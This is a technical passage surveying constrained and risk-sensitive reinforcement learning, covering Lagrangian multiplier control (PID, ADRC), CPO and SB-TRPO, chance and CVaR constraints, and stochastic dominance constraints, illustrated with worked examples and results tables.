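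In the machine example, the loop from the previous section uses K_I = 5 alone and cycles indefinitely. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 5 stops this cycling. Downtime is 27%, 26% and 21% in the first three rounds, falls to about 4% in rounds 5 and 6, rises briefly to 12%, and from round 11 stays within half a percentage point of the 10% limit. The first three rounds are still far too high because the controller can respond to a violation only after measuring it.

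Under the plain update, the policy parameters follow a second-order equation like that of a weight on a spring, damped only by the curvature of the reward and cost functions. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping in the directions that change the cost. This term is zero at the resting point, so it leaves that point unchanged.

In one of their tests, a four-legged robot had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training under the plain update, while PID control reduced the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain updates, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned a reward of 2.91 during training, with mean costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7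 for the plain update. An agent with no safety constraint earned 2.96 at a cost of 19.9, so neither method made much difference.

### Fixed and updated multipliers

Spoor and colleagues tested how much the value of λ matters by training PPO agents on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They used about 25 fixed values of λ per task and ten random seeds for each value, then plotted the final return and cost against λ to see where the cost crossed the limit. The crossing point differed from task to task, and they found no general rule for predicting it. As λ increased past that point, the return kept falling, so only a narrow range of values gave both an acceptable cost and a good return.

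Return and cost were almost linearly related in the tasks. The machine has the same property, and a tiny change in λ flips its best policy from one extreme to the other. The near-linear relation may partly explain why the trained agents were so sensitive to λ. Spoor and colleagues also did not rescale the rewards, and doing so might have made the best values of λ more similar across tasks.

Updating λ during training did at least as well as the best fixed value. Both gave the same final return and cost on the Circle and Goal tasks, and updating λ gave a higher return on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning. An updated λ starts near zero, so the agent first learns to earn reward and then to do so safely, while a fixed λ makes it cautious from the start. On Push, however, training had not fully converged, so some of the advantage there may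 have come from faster learning.

They then compared the plain update with a controller that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The table gives the best return achieved while the cost was within the limit. It also gives the share of training spent above the limit, counted from when the cost first reached it.

| Task | Plain: best return | Plain: above limit | PID: best return | PID: above limit |
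|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The controller's multiplier was smoother on all four tasks, but it reduced violations on only two. The choice of gains may explain why it failed to do so on Goal. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, so if a policy exceeds the limit by 30, the integral term takes about 330 updates to add 1 to λ. Spoor and colleagues tried fixed values of λ up to 7.5 on this task. They tested only one set of gains for the controller and concluded that PID control needs careful tuning.

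They also question whether violations during training should count against these methods at all. A designer who trains in simulation can save the best policy that met the limit and deploy it, which avoids stopping at a bad point in the cycle. The saved policy still needs to be tested on new episodes, because if the cost estimates are noisy, the policy with the best recorded figures may just have had a lucky set of episodes.

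### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything other than λ that affects the cost, including policy changes and noise, as a single disturbance, without modeling why the cost changes. An estimator called an observer calculates the size of this disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it.

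The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to d. For example, with a starting cost of 60 and no initial trend, a limit of 25, and a tightening speed of 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start, when the policy is far from safe, but by design it allows early violations.

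With e = J_c − r as the distance from the target, the multiplier becomes

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂) e + ωk₁ ∫e dt + (k₂ + ω) e′ − r″,

where k₁ and k₂ are gains, ω sets how fast the observer adapts, and the primes denote rates of change. The first three terms are proportional, integral and derivative control, so the observer ends up as part of the gains. If the target stays at d, the formula is ordinary PID control. The practical differences are therefore the moving target and a rule for setting ω, which Zhang and colleagues calculate from how sharply the cost has been changing. They prove that the method estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control and with less delay, but the proof concerns a simplified model of training.

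They compared the three updates on two tasks. Each cell gives the share of training in violation, followed by the mean cost.

| Base algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68%, 43.4 | 62%, 33.7 | 42%, 29.2 |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55%, 31.0 | 45%, 25.8 | 29%, 20.5 |
| PPO, racing car to a goal | 81%, 54.2 | 72%, 49.0 | 47%, 30.1 |
| TRPO, racing car to a goal | 64%, 43.7 | 49%, 30.9 | 34%, 22.0 |

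Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is an older algorithm related to PPO that explicitly limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. With TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data, ADRC reduced violations on the racing task only from 75% under the plain update to 71%.

These figures do not include reward, and a method can lower its cost by giving up reward. Zhang and colleagues report both reward and cost for fully trained policies on a swimming robot. With TRPO, reward was higher with ADRC than with PID (36.3 against 28.7), cost was lower (19.0 against 21.3), and violations fell from 38% to 12%. With PPO, reward was about the same (29.4 against 30.1), cost fell from 22.4 to 16.8, and violations fell from 28% to 14%.

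The moving target seems to prevent many violations. On the racing task with PPO, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the automatic setting of ω raised the rate to 54%. Tuning also matters. Changing k₁ from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, although even the worst setting had a lower rate than PID's 79%.

The augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty also damps oscillations. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines the augmented Lagrangian with a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The method met its cost limits on every task tested.

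### Constrained Policy Optimization

The main early alternative was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. It does not carry a multiplier from one iteration to the next. At each iteration it solves a small constrained problem for Δ, the change in the network's parameters:

maximise g_r · Δ subject to J_c(π) + g_c · Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

Here g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix F measures how much a parameter change alters the action probabilities. The first constraint replaces the true cost with a linear approximation. The second keeps the step inside a trust region, where that approximation should be reasonably accurate. CPO then tests the step on the collected data and shortens it if necessary. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost most.

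For example, suppose the machine works fast 10% of the time (p = 10%), so that it is broken 3.8% of the time. A linear approximation at that point predicts that downtime will reach the 10% limit when p is 26.6%. The actual downtime there is 9.6%, so the approximation errs on the safe side. If the curve bent the other way, the same calculation would lead to a violation whenever the trust region was large enough to allow the step.

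Simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better when Ray and colleagues compared them in 2019, even though CPO was designed to guarantee that every iteration would nearly satisfy the limit. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO and its relatives earned rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but were less safe, particularly for robots with many joints and sensors. However, Lagrangian methods had trouble learning to earn reward with robot arms. In the car test from *Saute RL*, CPO earned a reward of 2.91 at a mean cost of 16.8, almost the same as the plain Lagrangian method.

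### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear and tear, but not for collisions with people. If any violation is unacceptable, the limit d has to be zero. Costs are never negative, so J_c − d is then never negative either, and the Lagrange multiplier λ can rise but never fall. One overshoot therefore leaves the agent permanently too cautious. The Slater condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

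CPO has a different difficulty. It can get stuck at a suboptimal policy, as *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a two-state example. The example can be pictured as a robot at a doorway. Inside the room, one action earns the reward and another may cause damage, so the best policy is to enter and always take the first action. But an untrained robot sometimes takes the dangerous action, so entering more often raises the expected cost, and CPO never increases the probability of entering. Training doesn't remove this obstacle, because the trust region keeps the probability of the dangerous action above zero. A robot that starts by entering half the time can therefore never earn more than half the best reward.

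Wagner and colleagues' method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires each step to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest cost reachable within the trust region is 16, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 17. The rest of the step can go towards improving reward. With β = 1, the method is essentially CPO.

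In practice, the algorithm computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4. If the cost must fall by 3, the mixture is 80% cost step and 20% reward step. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, also to the best reward available at that cost.

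One experiment compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks, using a cost limit of zero and five random seeds. Each table cell gives the mean reward, the mean cost and the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5, 0.28, 99% | 0.96, 0.98, 99% | 8.7, 22, 86% | 13, 18, 81% |
| Point robot, push | 0.43, 8.0, 79% | −1.6, 5.8, 77% | −0.47, 27, 59% | −0.65, 9.3, 78% |
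| Car, push | 0.53, 14, 71% | −1.4, 4.2, 93% | −0.2, 34, 65% | −0.21, 6.3, 89% |
| Point robot, goal | 2.4, 18, 68% | −1.5, 9.3, 86% | 2.8, 42, 47% | 0.11, 17, 79% |
| Car, goal | 2.1, 18, 66% | −0.89, 13, 82% | 2.6, 54, 45% | 0.29, 16, 75% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860, 0.0003, 100% | 880, 0, 100% | 890, 2.9, 58% | 160, 2.1, 60% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49, 0.87, 98% | −3.8, 0.02, 99% | 40, 6.5, 57% | 21, 6.3, 33% |

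SB-TRPO is the only one of these four methods with a positive reward and at least 66% violation-free episodes on every task. CPO is usually safer, but its reward is negative on five of the seven tasks because it avoids hazards without completing the task. The hopper task is an exception, and CPO performs as well as SB-TRPO there. Among the other methods, P3O, which adds a growing penalty to PPO, earned a reward of 110 on the swimmer task at a mean cost of 0.22, though only 88% of its episodes were free of violations.

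On the four push and goal tasks, between a fifth and a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still included a violation. No method came close to perfect safety on these tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed. They suspect that infrequent cost signals and noisy gradient estimates limit all the methods.

A zero limit may be unfair to methods designed for positive limits. When Wagner and colleagues gave the other methods a limit of 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety fell.

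### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. If the limit must hold from every state, this can make the agent too cautious in safe areas and too reckless near hazards. A multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs a separate λ(s), so the weight can be high at the edge of a hazard and low in open space.

Networks that set a separate multiplier for each state tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. First, a network generalises between similar states, so raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. Second, the agent stops visiting a hazard once it has learned to avoid it, so the network trains mostly on other states and may lose the high multiplier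 that kept the agent away.

Their method, SAC-ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, which responds to a violation immediately. It also changes how the network learns. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of future violations from state s. The algorithm first computes a target for each sampled state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where ρ is the strength of the penalty, and then trains the network to match these targets. The usual approach of moving the network's parameters directly along the gradient would change λ(s) by amounts that depend on the network's structure as well as on the violation. The multiplier network also updates less often than the policy, to give the policy time to respond.

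Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better safety, higher returns and more stable training than existing methods. Their convergence proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex. The second assumption fails even for the machine, whose downtime is not convex in the policy. The zero-limit problem also applies here. F(s) is never negative, so no target is ever below the current multiplier, and with exact estimates a multiplier that has risen too far would not come down again.

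Multipliers can also be adjusted after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) studies agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task from their recent experience while the network's parameters stay fixed. Its method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and then rescales the probabilities. After each episode, λ rises if the cost was above the budget and falls if it was below. This resembles the update that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use during operation, but the network does not have to be trained for every possible λ.

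For a given history, raising λ never raises the predicted cost of the next action. But the prediction covers only that action, so this does not guarantee that the whole episode will stay within budget. Tests compared A-Lag with the same kind of agent without the multiplier in five environments, including navigation with hidden hazards and running with an unknown speed limit. A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five and a lower final return in four.

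## What does a limit on expected cost leave unprotected, and what does stochastic dominance add?

A limit on expected cost gives little protection against rare disasters, because a policy can offset them with long stretches of low cost. Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The steady policy causes scratches on every trip, at a cost of 1. The risky policy has a 10% chance of a crash per trip, at a cost of 10, and otherwise causes no damage. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, so both meet a limit of 1. If the risky policy earns slightly more reward, it is the better choice under that limit. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a self-driving car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small probability of a collision.

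### Stronger limits

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost C of a run exceeds a threshold d:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

It ignores how large the excess is. With d = 5 and δ = 10%, the risky policy is acceptable whether a crash costs 10 or 10,000. A low threshold can even reverse the ranking: with d = 0.5 and δ = 10%, the risky policy is acceptable and the steady one is not. (The name is ambiguous. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that "chance-constrained Markov decision process" also refers to a problem in which the rewards or costs themselves are uncertain.)

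Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the steady policy, it is 1 at every level. For the risky policy, it is 10 at the 10% level, 5 at the 20% level and 1 at the 100% level, where it equals the expected cost. CVaR depends on how bad the bad outcomes are, but the designer must choose both a level and a limit. A limit of 5 rules out the risky policy at the 10% level but allows it at the 20% level.

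A limit at every step can apply to the expected cost or to the actual cost. A limit on expected cost prevents a policy from deferring its costs to later steps, but it still averages over runs. A limit on actual cost must hold at every step with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and note that limits that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than limits on expectations.

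A limit on the variance would also distinguish the two policies, whose variances are 0 and 9. But variance increases with unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. If the steady policy improved so that a tenth of its trips caused no damage, its variance would rise from 0 to 0.09, although no trip caused more damage than before.

The table applies the main limits to one trip, assuming all the damage happens in a single step. The last column lists what is required to make each limit linear in an occupation measure.

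| Limit | Steady | Risky | Needed for linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | meets | meets | nothing |
| Expected cost at most 1 at each step | meets | meets | the time step as part of the state |
| No step ever costs more than 5 | meets | breaks | removal of the costly actions |
| Total cost above 5 in at most 5% of runs | meets | breaks | the remaining budget as part of the state |
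| CVaR at the 10% level at most 5 | meets | breaks | the remaining budget, and a fixed threshold |

### Why some limits need a larger state

The ordinary occupation measure does not determine whether a policy satisfies a chance constraint on a whole run. For example, the machine operator's single coin toss has the same occupation measure as the 5/18 policy, but the machine is broken more than 20% of the time in 35% of the long runs under the coin toss and in none of those under the 5/18 policy.

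Adding memory to the state solves the problem, and a yes-or-no record is enough if the aim is to limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses two binary variables. The first equals 1 while the path has stayed safe, and the second equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. A run has at most one first unsafe step, so the expected sum of the second variable over the run equals the probability of a violation. This expected sum is an ordinary expected cost in the enlarged process.

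A common shortcut for limiting the probability of any unsafe step is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller. Wachi and colleagues classify this as a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. If a robot enters a danger zone in 1% of runs and stays there for 20 steps each time, the expected number is 0.2. Enforcing a 5% limit this way would reject the policy, even though it is safe in 99% of runs.

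For a limit d on total cost, the state has to include the remaining budget b. The budget starts at d, and a step with cost c changes it to (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. If costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. A limit on the total that must hold with probability one therefore becomes a limit at every step, which is the idea behind *Saute RL*. A chance constraint becomes a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. The drawback is that tracking the budget on a grid of 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100.

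CVaR needs one more step. It can be written as

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α }.

For a fixed threshold t, the only unknown is the expected cost in excess of t, which an ordinary MDP method can handle if the state records how much of t remains. But the best t depends on the policy, and this makes a CVaR limit nonconvex. Suppose one policy always costs 5, and another costs 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Both have a CVaR of 5 at the 10% level. If a fair coin decides between them, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of 2.5% that cost 10 and 7.5% that cost 5, for an average of 6.25. A mixture of two policies that meet a CVaR limit can therefore violate it, which never happens with a limit on expected cost.

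Muni and colleagues address the easier problem of optimising CVaR with no separate limit. A 2011 method by Bäuerle and Ott included the remaining threshold in the state, but it gave the learner no feedback until the end of a run. The new method penalises each step by the amount it adds to the excess over the threshold. If 3 of the threshold remains, a cost of 5 brings a penalty of 2, and all later costs count in full. The learner therefore gets feedback as soon as it exceeds the threshold. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of each state's value, converges from any bounded starting guess. Because the method solves the problem for every starting threshold, running the algorithm once covers all risk levels.

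Muni and colleagues report that several algorithms split CVaR into a recursion over steps, but that papers from 2023 and 2025 showed this recursion does not lead to the best policy. Nested risk has a valid recursion because it applies CVaR afresh at every step, but it does not measure the CVaR of the total cost. For two trips under the risky policy, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of the 1% with two crashes and another 9% with one, so the CVaR of the total is 11. Nested CVaR is 20, as if both trips were certain to end in a crash. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), almost all nested measures also lack law invariance, so two policies with the same distribution of returns can receive different ratings.

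### Learning under a chance constraint

Learning with a larger state does not necessarily require much more data. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), Lu and Yi prove this for processes with finitely many states and actions.

Their method puts the remaining budget on a grid. It rounds the starting budget down and every charge up, and it stops counting at a horizon H, after which the remaining discounted cost is too small to matter. It sets aside an allowance for that remainder, so any run that passes the rounded test is also within the true budget. Let q(s,b,h) be the probability of running out of budget from state s with budget b at step h. Then

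q(s,b,h) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) q(s′,b′,h + 1),

where a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget after paying for it. At the horizon, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities P, so it samples every state-action pair equally often and uses the worst probabilities consistent with the samples. With high probability, the resulting q is at least the true violation probability for all candidate policies simultaneously, so the learner can check any number of them with the same data.

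Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is of order

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted loss of reward. The loss is measured against the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin ρ below the allowed violation probability. The first term is the same as for an ordinary MDP, and the second is the price of certifying safety. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the second term is a quarter of the first. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

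Finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even when the model is known and nothing in it is random. The proof turns the knapsack problem into a process with one step per item. Taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, and the weight limit is the safety budget. The sample bound therefore assumes a planner that can solve such problems. It also assumes a fixed limit on the number of states that can follow any action.

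Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the discounted severity of line overloads was allowed to exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. They compared it with an expected-cost limit strict enough to guarantee the same 15% bound. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative cost exceeds d is at most its mean divided by d, so limiting the mean to δd keeps that probability within δ. This limit can be stricter than necessary. Keeping the delivery robot's chance of a cost above 5 within 5% this way requires an expected cost of at most 0.25, which rules out the steady policy even though its cost never exceeds 1.

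On the grid, the best policy under the expected-cost limit had a reward of 4.455, about 0.2% less than the 4.464 for the best policy under the chance constraint. The methods differed more in how much data they needed. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the chance-constrained method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best one every time. The expected-cost method could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples or fewer.

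### First- and second-order dominance

Chance and CVaR limits each constrain one feature of the cost distribution, which the designer must choose. Stochastic dominance compares the whole distribution with that of a benchmark Y. The idea began in statistics in the 1940s and 1950s, and economists adopted it in the 1960s to compare risky investments. For the robot, the comparison uses the safety measure z = −cost.

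X dominates Y at first order if, for every level η,

P(X ≤ η) ≤ P(Y ≤ η).

X is then at least as good as Y at every quantile. For example, its worst 1% and its median are no worse than Y's. In *Optimization Under First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Dentcheva and Ruszczynski describe the dominance constraint as a continuum of chance constraints, one for each η.

X dominates Y at second order if every increasing concave utility function u gives E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]. Concavity means that each additional unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before, so second-order dominance means that no risk-averse person would prefer Y. It is equivalent to comparing the shortfalls at every level:

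E[min(X − η, 0)] ≥ E[min(Y − η, 0)] for every η.

Neither of the robot's policies dominates the other at first order. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the steady policy gives −1 and the risky one −10, but in the other nine tenths the steady policy gives −1 and the risky one 0. The shortfalls are easier to rank:

| Level η | Steady | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
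| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

The steady policy is never worse, so it dominates at second order. At η = 0, the shortfall is minus the expected cost, and the two policies tie. A limit on expected cost uses only the η = 0 row.

### Why shortfalls are enough

Each function min(x − η, 0) is itself increasing and concave, so anything that dominates under all such utilities must have better shortfalls. The converse holds because these functions are the building blocks of all the others. Take a utility with slope 3 below −5, slope 1 between −5 and 0, and slope 0 above that. It equals

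u(x) = 2 min(x + 5, 0) + min(x, 0).

The weights 2 and 1 are the drops in slope at the two kinks. A concave function's slope never rises, so the weights are never negative. If X's shortfalls are no larger than Y's at both kinks, then their weighted sum is no larger either, so E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]. For the robot, the expected utility is −1 under the steady policy and −2 under the risky one. A smooth concave utility is a limit of functions with more and more kinks. If it is still rising at the top of the range, one more kink there accounts for the remaining slope.

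When the benchmark has finitely many possible values y₁ < … < y_m, it is enough to check the shortfalls at those values. Between neighbouring values, the benchmark's shortfall is linear in η, while X's is concave and so never falls below the straight line joining its endpoints. If X is at least as good as the benchmark at both ends of an interval, it is therefore at least as good throughout. Below y₁ the benchmark has no shortfall, and the inequality at y₁ ensures that X has none either. Above y_m the benchmark's shortfall worsens by one unit for each unit increase in η, and X's can't worsen any faster.

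If the steady policy is the benchmark, its only value is −1, so there is a single inequality, which requires that the cost never exceed 1. If the risky policy is the benchmark, its values are −10 and 0. The inequality at −10 requires that the cost never exceed 10, and the one at 0 requires that the expected cost be at most 1. A robot that cannot do more than 10 of damage always satisfies the first, so only the expected-cost limit constrains it.

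Other benchmarks with a mean cost of 1 fall between these extremes. Suppose the benchmark cost is 3 with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Then no trip may cost more than 3, the part of the cost above 1 may average at most 0.4, and the cost itself may average at most 1.

### The connection with CVaR

Second-order dominance is also equivalent to having a CVaR of cost no higher than the benchmark's at every level α. Dominance implies the CVaR condition because the expected excess cost over every threshold t is no higher than the benchmark's, so the minimum over t in the CVaR formula is no higher either. The converse uses quantiles. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, formulate the order with Lorenz curves, which add up the outcomes from the worst upwards. Dividing the sum for the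 worst fraction α by α gives the average of that fraction, which is minus the CVaR of the cost.

Finitely many shortfall inequalities are enough for a finite benchmark, but a fixed list of CVaR levels may not be. With the risky policy as the benchmark, the natural levels to check are 10% and 100%, where its CVaR is 10 and 1 respectively. A policy that costs 20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing has the same CVaR at both levels, but its highest cost is twice the benchmark's. Checking the 5% level as well would rule this policy out. If all outcomes are equally likely, the necessary levels are known in advance, and Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that the problem is numerically tractable.

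The shortfall form also avoids the nonconvexity of a single CVaR limit. Its thresholds η come from the benchmark and do not change with the policy, so each inequality is linear in the distribution of outcomes. A mixture of two policies that dominate the benchmark therefore also dominates it.

### Making dominance a constraint

For decades, researchers used dominance mainly to compare existing options. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced the idea of using it as a constraint in an optimisation problem in a short 2003 paper, which they followed with *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2004). The decision-maker maximises an objective f over all decisions whose random outcome X dominates a benchmark Y.

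Their main result concerns the Lagrange multipliers. Each shortfall inequality has a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian adds up the multipliers times the differences in shortfall. But a sum of functions min(x − y_i, 0) with nonnegative weights is an increasing concave utility function, so the Lagrangian can be written as

L = f + E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)], where u(x) = Σ μ_i min(x − y_i, 0).

The multiplier for the whole dominance constraint is therefore a utility function. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that, under suitable conditions, the best decision maximises f + E[u(X)] for some such utility function u. For first-order dominance, the multipliers are increasing step functions.

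The robot shows what such a utility looks like. Before each trip it can now choose between three ways of driving. Careful driving earns 1 and causes no damage, steady driving earns 2, and risky driving earns 2.9. The benchmark is last year's record, in which 4% of trips had a crash that cost 10, 40% had scratches that cost 1, and the rest had no damage. Let k be the share of risky trips and w the share of steady ones. The average reward is 1 + w + 1.9k. The benchmark's values are −10, −1 and 0, which give three requirements:

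- No trip costs more than 10, which is always true.
- The part of the cost above 1 averages at most 0.36, so 0.9k ≤ 0.36.
- The whole cost averages at most 0.8, so w + k ≤ 0.8.

The best choice is k = 0.4 and w = 0.4, for an average reward of 2.16. With only the limit on average cost, the robot would drive riskily on 80% of trips and earn 2.52, but it would crash twice as often as last year.

Both binding requirements have a multiplier of 1, so the utility is u(z) = min(z, 0) + min(z + 1, 0). The penalty is 1 for the first unit of damage on a trip and 2 for each further unit, whereas an ordinary multiplier would penalize every unit equally. All three ways of driving then have a net value of 1: careful driving yields 1 with no penalty, steady driving yields 2 − 1, and risky driving yields 2.9 − 0.1 × 19. As with the machine at λ = 1.5, the right multipliers produce a tie and do not determine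 the shares.

### Convexity and computation

Second-order dominance is easier to work with than first-order dominance when a decision averages outcomes, as it does in a portfolio. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering*, give an example in which Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both Y and −Y dominate Y at first order because they have the same distribution. Their average is always 0, which dominates Y at second order, but not at first order because it never reaches 1. They prove more generally that if the underlying randomness is fine-grained enough, the outcomes that dominate Y at second order are exactly those that can be approximated by averages of outcomes that dominate Y at first order.

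Randomising between policies, by contrast, averages their distributions rather than their outcomes. A coin toss between Y and −Y still gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it still dominates Y at first order. First- and second-order dominance constraints on the cost of a single step are therefore linear in the occupation measure, a property Haskell and Jain build on for infinite-horizon processes.

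In portfolio-like problems, first-order constraints usually require integer programs, which are much harder to solve than the linear programs for second-order constraints. *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints* gives more compact versions of both and finds that dropping the whole-number requirement from the first-order program yields a second-order one. Size is still an obstacle. In a comparison on eight assets, *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) reports 506 dominance constraints for Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's formulation and 550 for a 2004 alternative. Its own method needed three because it checks dominance only at a few critical points.

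*Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses the utility functions directly. In standard programs, the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes, so a thousand outcomes can mean a million variables. The paper's algorithm instead draws a sample of outcomes, looks for the levels η at which the sample violates the constraint, and changes the decision to reduce the violation. In effect, it keeps searching for a utility function under which the benchmark is still better. It used less memory and computation than existing methods on problems from finance and supply chains.

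### Choosing a benchmark

The main argument for dominance constraints is that nobody has to specify a utility function. People find it hard to say how much worse a loss of 10 is than a loss of 1, and the members of a safety board may disagree. If the outcome dominates the benchmark at second order, every risk-averse member will accept it over the benchmark. Data for the benchmark can also be easy to find, since last year's record or a human operator's performance can serve as the benchmark.

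But somebody has to choose that benchmark, and the theory doesn't explain how. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025), for example, takes the benchmark as given. A poor benchmark permits poor behaviour. With last year's record as the benchmark, the robot crashed on 4% of its trips under the best policy, which was the most the constraint allowed. If that year was unusually bad, the robot could repeat it and still satisfy the constraint. If the benchmark is too ambitious, there may be no policy that dominates it.

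The order is also partial, so many pairs of distributions have no ranking. A policy that costs 1.01 on every trip does not dominate the risky policy, because its expected cost is 0.01 higher. Most people would probably accept that increase to avoid a 10% chance of a crash, but a constraint with the risky policy as its benchmark rules out the safer policy.

Dominance can also be very strict about the worst outcomes. Suppose the steady policy is the benchmark, and a new policy causes no damage except on one trip in a million, when the damage is 1.01. The new policy does not dominate the benchmark, because some concave utility functions prefer the benchmark, such as one that counts damage above 1 a billion times as heavily as the rest. *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) makes the general objection that dominance has to hold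 for every suitable utility function, including some that describe quite unnatural behaviour.

Several relaxed orders try to exclude such extreme preferences. Leshno and Levy proposed the best-known one, almost stochastic dominance, in 2002. Its first-order version measures the area between the distribution functions of X and Y, and allows X to be worse than Y on at most a share ε of that area, where ε is less than one half. For example, a certain cost of 1 does not dominate a 10% chance of losing 100 at first order, because the gamble usually costs nothing. But the certain cost is worse on only 8.3% of the area, so it almost dominates the gamble for ε = 10%. *Almost Dominance* (2023) develops statistical tests for orders of this kind.

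Another relaxation, by Noyan and Rudolf, compares CVaR only over a smaller range of levels. Leaving out levels below two in a million would be enough for the new policy to be accepted. But the lowest levels may matter most for safety. A comparison with the steady policy that left out every level below 1% would also accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a cost of 100.

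## How do Haskell and Jain solve a process with a dominance constraint?

Haskell and Jain replace the dominance constraint with limits on expected shortfalls, one for each level η. Each limit is linear in the occupation measure, so they can still find the best policy with a linear program.

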